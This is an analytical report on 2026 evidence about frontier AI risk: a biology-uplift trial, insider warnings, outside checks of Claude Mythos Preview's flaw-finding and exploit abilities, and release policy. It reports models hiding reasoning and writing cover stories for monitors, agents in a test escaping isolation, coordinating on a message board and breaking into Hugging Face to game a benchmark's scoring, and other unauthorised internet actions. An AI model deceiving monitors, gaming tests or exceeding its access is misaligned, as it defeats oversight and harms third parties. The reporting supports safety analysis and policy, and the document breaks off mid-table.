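Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks modelled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

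The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely.

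The trial gives some support to the view that companies exaggerate how dangerous their models are. Models that outperform experts on written biology tests did not make most beginners competent at laboratory work. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, they calculated, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Someone who had thought such an effect 50% likely should lower that to about 40% on learning that the result was not significant:

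0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

Here 0.64 is the chance of missing a real doubling of the odds, and 0.95 is roughly the chance of finding nothing if AI has no effect. The trial was more likely to detect a tripling (73%), and the same calculation lowers the probability of an effect that size from 50% to about 22%.

The trial differed from a real attack in some ways that make the risk look higher and others that make it look lower. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so their successes overstate what a novice could do alone. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst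 case.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, paid for part of the trial, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies helped design it. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. They registered their main measure in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI, which made it difficult for anyone to influence the result.

The trial's results are consistent with Kaplan's claim, but mainly because the claim was modest. Anthropic had said it could not rule out serious help to novices, and the trial does not rule it out either, since its results allow for an effect of up to 2.6 times. The results fit poorly with the more alarming idea that Opus 4 could guide an ordinary beginner through building a virus.

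### What unnamed employees can establish

In the November 2026 Axios report, Mills relayed claims that the strongest internal models had become hard or even impossible to contain or control in tests. Some had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Sources attributed part of the problem to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, because more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

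The report is good evidence that people at both companies are having this argument, and neither company denied it. A spokesperson for OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and one for Anthropic said "the hardest safety work is still ahead". Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models pursue their intended goals, had already written under his own name in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

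Mills's story is much weaker evidence about how dangerous any particular model is. Apart from incidents that were already public, Mills does not identify the models, tests or results behind these claims, so outsiders cannot check them. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and some of the sources work elsewhere. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who are not worried. Several sources may have relied on the same internal test report.

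Employees risk less when they give a warning anonymously. Those who resign in protest give up a salary and perhaps a career, as some did in February, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his departure in September, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported it among a series of warnings from insiders. A resignation is strong evidence that the person is sincere, but they can still misjudge a model. Unnamed employees who own shares may also have something to lose. Anthropic's shares fell below their original sale price on the day the report appeared, IBTimes UK notes, though the fall may have had other causes.

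Laboratory staff have good reasons to stay anonymous. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI passed on similar fears from unnamed staff in a report commissioned by the US State Department. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* reports that, according to Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, many of them expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. One of their claims, that many laboratories could not stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing their models, was specific enough for later evidence to support it. A year later Anthropic itself acknowledged that it was still vulnerable to state-backed attackers.

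Some of Mills's sources would solve the problem by keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson disagreed that this is enough, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The statement is somewhat credible because it goes against the company's interest in avoiding oversight before release. If the spokesperson is right, a rule that covers only release would not address much of what the employees fear.

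The employees' account could become stronger evidence without their names becoming public. A legislative committee could protect the employees from dismissal and ask them in private which model escaped control, in which test, and what the company did next. It could then demand the test records and show them to independent experts.

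## How Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview stood up to outside checks

Anthropic's April announcement made four claims about Claude Mythos Preview:

- it finds serious flaws in important software;
- it can turn flaws into working attacks;
- it is far better at both than earlier models;
- releasing it to everyone would therefore be unsafe.

Outsiders have tested some of these claims much more thoroughly than others. The claims also need to be judged separately, because the model could have every ability Anthropic described and still pose little marginal risk.

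### Anthropic's own evidence

Anthropic mostly used examples to show that the model finds serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues put a program in an isolated computing environment and asked the model to find a security flaw in it. Many copies of the model worked on different files, and another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that years of automated testing had missed, but Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought attackers would struggle to use it.

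Because most of the flaws were still unrepaired, Anthropic published hashes of its reports on some of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, so once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is the same. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious. On that question, Anthropic cited security professionals it had hired, who reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

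The evidence that the model can build attacks came from Anthropic's own tests comparing it with earlier models, so it also supported the claim of a large lead. Besides the Firefox experiment, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the crashes they caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic also ran CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to trigger known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

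Anthropic supported its claim about release with an argument rather than a measurement. It expects language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did, but thinks attackers could benefit first if developers release the models carelessly.

### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

Anthropic's most prominent example was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which Mythos Preview found and exploited without human help. Within two days, the security firm AISLE had published the sceptics' best test of that example. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, describes giving the flawed piece of code to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. He told each model where the code's data came from and asked it to look for security problems.

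All eight models detected the flaw on the first attempt. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, compared with at least $25 for Mythos Preview.

The result shows that recognising this flaw did not require a restricted model. But Fort had already picked out the relevant code. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in FreeBSD has to decide which parts of a huge codebase to examine, which is much harder than assessing the security of one short passage. Fort acknowledges this, and says his results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic search. Some of his prompts also contained hints.

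The OpenBSD flaw was harder to recognise, even in isolation. Only one of the eight models produced the full chain of reasoning that explains it. Another, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

A model that searches for flaws also has to recognise safe code. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort gave seven models the original and repaired versions, usually three times each. They found the flaw in all 20 runs on the original code but also reported one in 13 of the 19 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, and it failed a simpler test on a different program.

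False alarms matter more in a search because most code is safe. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 passages contain a flaw. A model with Fort's average results would find all ten but raise about 6,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 700 would be real. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than code that closely resembles a known flaw, but even a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 50 false alarms for every real flaw.

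Fort replies that the system around the model matters more than the model. Software can select promising code, run cheap models over all of it and use further checks to discard false alarms. Anthropic's own set-up did much of this, ranking files by how likely they were to contain flaws and having a second copy of the model review the reports. AISLE later tested the idea by running its scanner on whole codebases. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as the 3.6-billion-parameter one and also found new flaws in FreeBSD, which the maintainers confirmed.

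The new flaws are better evidence than the repeated detection, because AISLE did not know about them in advance. Others have had similar results with existing models. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos, a security engineer, replicated findings from Mythos using Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, with software that managed the models' work.

AISLE has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a system for finding and repairing flaws with any company's models, and it benefits if customers believe that the system matters most. It also has relevant experience, having found all 12 flaws repaired in one security release of the encryption software OpenSSL, and it published the full transcripts of its tests. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* later counted three publicly recorded FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. These counts are too small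 to rank the two companies, and Fort notes that both may have findings they have not yet made public.

Yann LeCun's objection that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results is therefore well supported for finding flaws, but much less so for building attacks. None of Fort's models reproduced the most inventive step of the FreeBSD attack. Several suggested alternatives, but he did not test whether they would work. Fort accepts that Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable and objects mainly to the idea that its abilities are exclusive.

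### What maintainers and partners found

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, is the best-known critic among software maintainers. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos Preview scan of curl that produced five reports. Three were false alarms, one described a bug with no effect on security, and one identified a real security flaw of low severity. In a passage quoted by Bubbles, Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools.

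Curl is an unusually hard test. Its developers had already used several AI scanners, so the easier flaws were probably gone. Stenberg had also signed a contract for direct access to the model but never got it, and someone else ran the scan for him. He could judge the reports he received but not whether a different set-up would have found more.

Later events make the curl result harder to interpret. In October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced fixes for 22 flaws, one serious enough to bring the next release forward. The spring scan missed any of these flaws that were already in the code, but some may be in code written since. Later that month, curl joined a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another curl maintainer had applied to join, so at least one maintainer thought Anthropic's scans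 might be useful.

Members of Project Glasswing reported much more. In May, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers but noted that it had not found any entirely new kinds of flaw.

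The partners know their own software better than any outside tester, but they are not neutral. They received free use of the model, and some, such as Amazon, sell access to Anthropic's models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation with no part in the project, counted the serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This fits Anthropic's claim, but the partners' free credits encouraged more searching, which could have caused the rise even if the model was no better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

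Mozilla's results are open to the same doubt. Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, but these totals do not account for how much effort went into each search. A fairer test would give both models the same code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were already good at it. In its view, the model's clearer advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. These advantages matter because people have to check every alarm.

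### How many flaws were real, serious and fixed

Anthropic also scanned more than a thousand open-source projects itself and has published running totals of the flaws. Outsiders can track flaws in these projects more easily than flaws in the partners' private software. The May figures cover Mythos Preview, while the November figures also include other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). The May totals for reported and repaired flaws come from the Cloud Security Alliance.

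| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (all rated high or critical by the model) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |

More than nine in ten of the reviewed flaws were real, which is strong evidence that the model's reports are not mostly false alarms. The reviewers were mainly outside security firms, though Anthropic had engaged them. They counted a flaw as real even if the maintainer was unlikely to fix it, for example because the affected code rarely runs. Anthropic sends the most serious candidates for review first, so the other 31,590 candidates may be less reliable. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without this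 review.

The model's severity ratings have held up less well. Of the 1,752 flaws it had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) at that level. Almost five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared the model's ratings with those of maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers therefore upheld at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings (51.3 ÷ 91.5).

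One reason to trust maintainers' ratings is that they know which parts of their code an attacker can reach, but some may play down flaws in their own work. Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws probably holds either way. By May, the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. If 62.4% of those ratings were correct, the total would be about 3,900, and at 56% it would be about 3,500. Both estimates depend on the flaws people checked being typical of the rest.

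Critics also object to how Anthropic presents its data. Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries, but in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he complained that there was "something fishy about the data" and that the company was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws, while its detailed list of reports included only 202. The list also contained 245 reports that Anthropic had withdrawn, which made him doubt the company's figure for how many reported flaws were real.

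It is reasonable to keep the details of unrepaired flaws secret for a while, but that does not explain why the totals disagree. The public record has grown over time. In April, VulnCheck found only 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and just one explicitly mentioned Glasswing. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 733 public identifiers, though some flaws have more than one.

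The small number of repairs does not show that the reports were wrong. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A repair is the clearest sign that a maintainer took a report seriously, so the 629 repairs show that at least that many flaws were worth fixing.

### Building attacks

The evidence that Mythos Preview can build attacks is stronger, because researchers outside Anthropic designed benchmarks that measure this ability directly. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported results from two of them. ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 repaired flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to take full control of that software. No other model took full control with the standard set-up, although one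 did so for two flaws with the help of proprietary software.

ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, covers 898 repaired flaws in a wider range of programs. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The test ran without security protections that a real attacker would often face. Epoch AI reports that only 60–70% of these flaws would allow a full attack, so Mythos Preview succeeded on a little over a quarter of the possible ones.

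These tests were not fully independent. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, but it gave the transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified the results. It also ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials on ExploitGym, and its security researchers contributed to that benchmark, as did researchers from OpenAI and Google.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on a simulated company network it built, called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

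AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, and that it completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts per model are too few for a precise comparison. If two equally capable models succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, those successes would split at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that either model is more reliable, though they are good evidence that both can complete the attack. The second network provides better evidence of a difference, because GPT-5.5 never completed it.

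The simulation made attacks easier. The model began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding is narrower than the public alarm might suggest, though many organisations have weak defences.

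Each attempt could also use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. The developer Simon Willison read the institute's analysis as support for Anthropic. But *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) also relays Drew Breunig's point that if more spending keeps producing better attacks, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers do. The danger then depends on the attacker's budget as well as the model's ability.

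### The lead over other models

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cybersecurity benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. First, some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Glasswing partners received in April. The institute's first test also used an earlier version, which explains its results. Second, both models scored close to the maximum on some older benchmarks, which hid any difference between them.

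Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds attacks. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The index supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in building attacks, though "a seven-month lead" is a more precise description than words like "watershed", which Carlini and colleagues used. The size of the lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because the two models' intervals overlap. Some of the scores also come from the developers themselves.

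There is no comparable index for finding flaws. Epoch AI could not find a public benchmark for this skill that was still hard enough to separate the best models. The evidence that Mythos Preview far exceeds earlier models is therefore good for building attacks but only suggestive for finding flaws.

### Whether general release would have been unsafe

Anthropic's claim about release depends on how fast people fix software, what attackers can already do and how well safeguards work, so proof of the model's abilities is not enough to support it.

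The slow pace of repairs supports Anthropic's claims. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to repair on average, and users then have to install the update. An attacker with the same model could use that time to find and exploit the same flaws. Epoch AI thinks that if such abilities became widely available, developers would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

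AISLE's results count against part of the claim, because if cheap models can already find many of the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview does not keep those flaws from attackers. But attackers must also be able to exploit the flaws, and Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in building attacks. The quiet after GPT-5.5's launch is only modestly reassuring, because GPT-5.5 was weaker than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic withheld.

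Safeguards are the least tested part of the claim. On 22 May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. It put Fable 5 on general sale 18 days later. Either its new safeguards were nearly ready in May or it came to accept more risk. The outside tests of Mythos Preview cannot show which, because they measured that model's abilities rather than the filters on Fable 5.

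On 6 October, Anthropic widened access for security professionals it had vetted, introducing three levels of access with fewer filters than the public gets. The company's position is therefore that the danger depends on who uses the model and with what safeguards. The evidence for that position supports rules on releasing models more directly than limits on building them.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against or missing | Bears on |
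|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview finds serious flaws | Reviewers confirmed over 90% of the flaws they checked; maintainers have repaired 629 found by Claude models | Garrity found that maintainers rated far fewer flaws as serious; Stenberg got one minor flaw from five reports | Capability |
| It can turn flaws into working attacks | Full control for 21 of 41 flaws on ExploitBench; AISI saw 6 complete network attacks in 10 attempts | The simulated network had no active defenders; ExploitGym switched off some protections | Capability |
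| It far exceeds earlier models | Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend, mainly for building attacks | Fort showed that cheap models recognise the FreeBSD flaw; no test compares searches on equal budgets | Capability, and the marginal risk of release |
| General release would be unsafe | Repairs are slow, and the model can build attacks that earlier models could not | Existing models already find many flaws; GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe; the tests did not cover safeguards | Release |

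## Whether limiting release limits the harm

Withholding a model prevents only the harm that its release would have caused. The model may still do damage inside the company, and another developer may soon release an equally capable one. Incidents in 2026 show how serious the risk inside the company is, and comparisons between the best models and open-weight ones give some idea of how soon an equally capable model might be released.

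### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark on which Mythos Preview had done so well, to test several of its models' ability to attack software. The models ran as agents, meaning copies that carry out tasks with software tools, and each agent was supposed to work alone without internet access. Instead they exchanged messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

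Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed the breach on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, and a more capable pre-release model. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that a research model meant only for internal use was responsible for most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, copying some private test data into a public dataset. A law requiring approval before release would not have applied to the research model, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

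The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products. Amodei's judgement that the attack did minimal economic damage seems fair, but the agents had enough access to do much more. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

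The agents were trying to pass the test by cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but some had read that the test also checked how they got it. These agents kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. The evaluator METR, which investigated with the safety organisation Redwood Research, also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. It counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and about 700 taking part in the attack.

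### Ability, containment and training

A less capable model would probably have stayed inside the test environment. OpenAI had checked the environment beforehand, but the agents escaped by combining several flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon.

But OpenAI also made the escape easier. The supposedly isolated environment relied on an internal server that could reach the internet. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of those in this test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company also missed or failed to act on several warnings. Agents first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, 46 days before they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and one internal team noticed at the time. When heavy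 agent activity crashed the internal server on 4 July, the people who repaired it did not realise what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI later tested its usual protections. The standard instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. Both results suggest that better containment would have prevented most of the harm, but they come from the company responsible, which had improved its monitors with the incident in mind. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when one successful agent can share what it finds with the rest.

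Training was a third cause. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Agents also passed goals to one another. One agent recognised in its written reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others saw the same message board and took no part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Agents with similar abilities behaved very differently, so a measure of capability alone would not have predicted which ones would attack.

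### Breaches during other tests

Claude models have also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three such incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which an outside company had set up the test environment wrongly and the models could reach the internet. Anadolu Agency identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. It reported that the incidents dated back to April and affected three organisations, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Only chosen customers can use Mythos 5, but Opus 4.7 belongs to a line of models that Anthropic sells to the public, so the problem was not confined to models that the company considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

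On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. This incident had a different cause, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. They needed tighter limits on what it could do online, or someone watching closely enough to stop it, rather than better isolation.

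In all these cases the testers had removed or reduced the usual safeguards. They had good reason to, since testing a model that refuses to attack shows little about how well it could. But a law that requires such tests for approval will lead to more of them, including by outside companies and government bodies, so it would need to set containment standards for testers as well as developers. Anthropic has started to do this privately. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

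The incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary internal use, such as employees writing code with a new model, because all the known attacks on outside systems happened in cybersecurity tests, where the model's task was to attack something. However, OpenAI's agents had already got around restrictions on messages and internet access during training in May and June. A rule that applied only after training would not have covered those cases.

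### Rules for models that stay inside a company

The Anthropic spokesperson who told Axios in November that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" was therefore right, at least about models under test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has a model that appears to be stronger than Mythos and that it does not plan to release. In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act against their intended goals in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason.

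*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes, warns against holding back public release unless developers also delay development and internal use. Delaying only public release can widen the gap between the models a company uses and those the public sees. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also think that an approach focused on public deployment misses some of the most serious future risks, which may come from internal use.

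Rules on use would not cover a case like the attack on Hugging Face if they only punished people who misuse a model. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and nobody had told the agents to attack. The law would have to require developers to take care, whatever their intentions.

OpenAI's response suggests what such a law could require. The company now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing that involves software tools. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to stop the activity. A legislature could make similar duties binding, add a duty to report escapes, and let inspectors check compliance. These rules would apply only to models above a certain level of ability, but they would not stop anyone from building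 a more capable one.

Supporters of capability limits can reply that OpenAI thought its test environment was secure, and that stronger models will find flaws their makers overlook. OpenAI's conduct partly supports this reply. It delayed training runs after the incident, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence that its safeguards worked. That is a reason to make further training conditional on proven containment. A fixed limit on capability needs stronger evidence that models escape even when developers monitor them properly and act on warnings. OpenAI did neither in July, so the break-in does not show whether good containment would hold.

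### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Restricting a model also does less good if people can soon download an equally capable one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months on its general measure of capability. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on its cybersecurity tasks. No single company can control these releases. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers that had released highly capable open-weight systems. Webster (2026) noted in August that such releases had "kept coming" despite speculation since January 2025 that the Chinese government would eventually force developers to be less open. Webster added that President Xi Jinping had just called for more openness.

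A model that is unusually far ahead may take longer to match. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend for cyberattacks. If open-weight models follow the same trend four to seven months behind, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. This rough estimate combines two different measures, but it overlaps with Anthropic's prediction that other companies would have such models between December 2026 and June 2027.

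There are theoretical reasons to expect followers to keep catching up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a standard formula for how a language model's errors fall as developers use more computing power:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L is the model's error in predicting text, C is training compute, and L₀ is the minimum error that no amount of compute can reduce. A and α are constants estimated from past models. With α at 0.155, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the error above the minimum. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what remains, so the improvement is smaller. Cheaper chips and better methods also let a developer with a fixed budget train better models each year. The leader pulls ahead at first, but the gap eventually shrinks as both developers approach the same minimum.

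The timing depends heavily on α. With the figures Gundlach and colleagues use, the gap is widest a little over three years after the smaller budget was last enough to train a leading model. With an older estimate of α, it is widest after about ten years. The theory is about predicting human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that people do not have. They found some evidence of convergence among models that are cheap to run, but their data on smaller models were inconclusive.

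Their analysis also suggests that a leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with many steps. The AI Security Institute's simulated network attack has 32 steps. If the steps were independent, a model that succeeded at 99% of them would complete the attack about 72% of the time, while one that succeeded at 95% would complete it about 19% of the time. Open-weight models could therefore look nearly as good as restricted ones on short tests and still be much less dangerous in a long attack.

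Competitors that catch up quickly weaken the case for limiting development as well as release. American limits of either kind would not bind Chinese developers, though restricting release may slow them by giving them fewer chances to copy the restricted model's answers.

### What defenders can do in a few months

A temporary restriction is useful if defenders can finish preparing before others match the model. Suppose that they need D months to prepare, start P months before the model exists, and have T months before an equivalent model is freely available. The time they remain exposed is:

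months exposed = D − P − T, or zero if the result is negative

The time needed to defend software can be short. The developer gives the model to the people who maintain important programs, and they find the flaws, repair them and send out updates. If this takes two months and open-weight models trail by four months, defenders finish in time even if they start only when the model appears. They can also use the same model attackers would use, so they can find many of the same flaws.

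The number of flaws is a bigger problem than the time each repair takes. Anthropic and its reviewers reported flaws much faster than maintainers repaired them, so the number of reported flaws with no known repair rose from about 1,500 in May to about 4,460 in November. Some repairs may have gone unrecorded, but maintainers probably had a longer list after five months of restricted access than before. Money and staff for repairs might do as much good as a longer restriction.

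Biological threats are harder because D is much longer for vaccines and stockpiles, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think perfect protection against pathogens is nearly impossible. If preparation took 24 months and began when the model appeared, a four-month lag would leave people exposed for 20 months. Starting a year earlier would reduce that to eight months. Restricting the model still helps because it delays the exposure and keeps the model from some would-be attackers. But it cannot replace preparation that begins before anyone has built the model.

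A government might try to solve this by refusing to approve the model until defences are ready. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that relying only on approval before release would lead to long delays. Meanwhile, a developer elsewhere might publish an equivalent model. Supporters of capability limits therefore have their best lead-time argument in biology, where not building the model is one of the few ways to postpone the danger for long enough. But the argument works only if other countries hold back too and models become able to give serious help with biological weapons.

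### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing a model

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known open-weight developers, said it might withhold some future models from download. Its policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each kind of risk.

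| Tier | The model's ability in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
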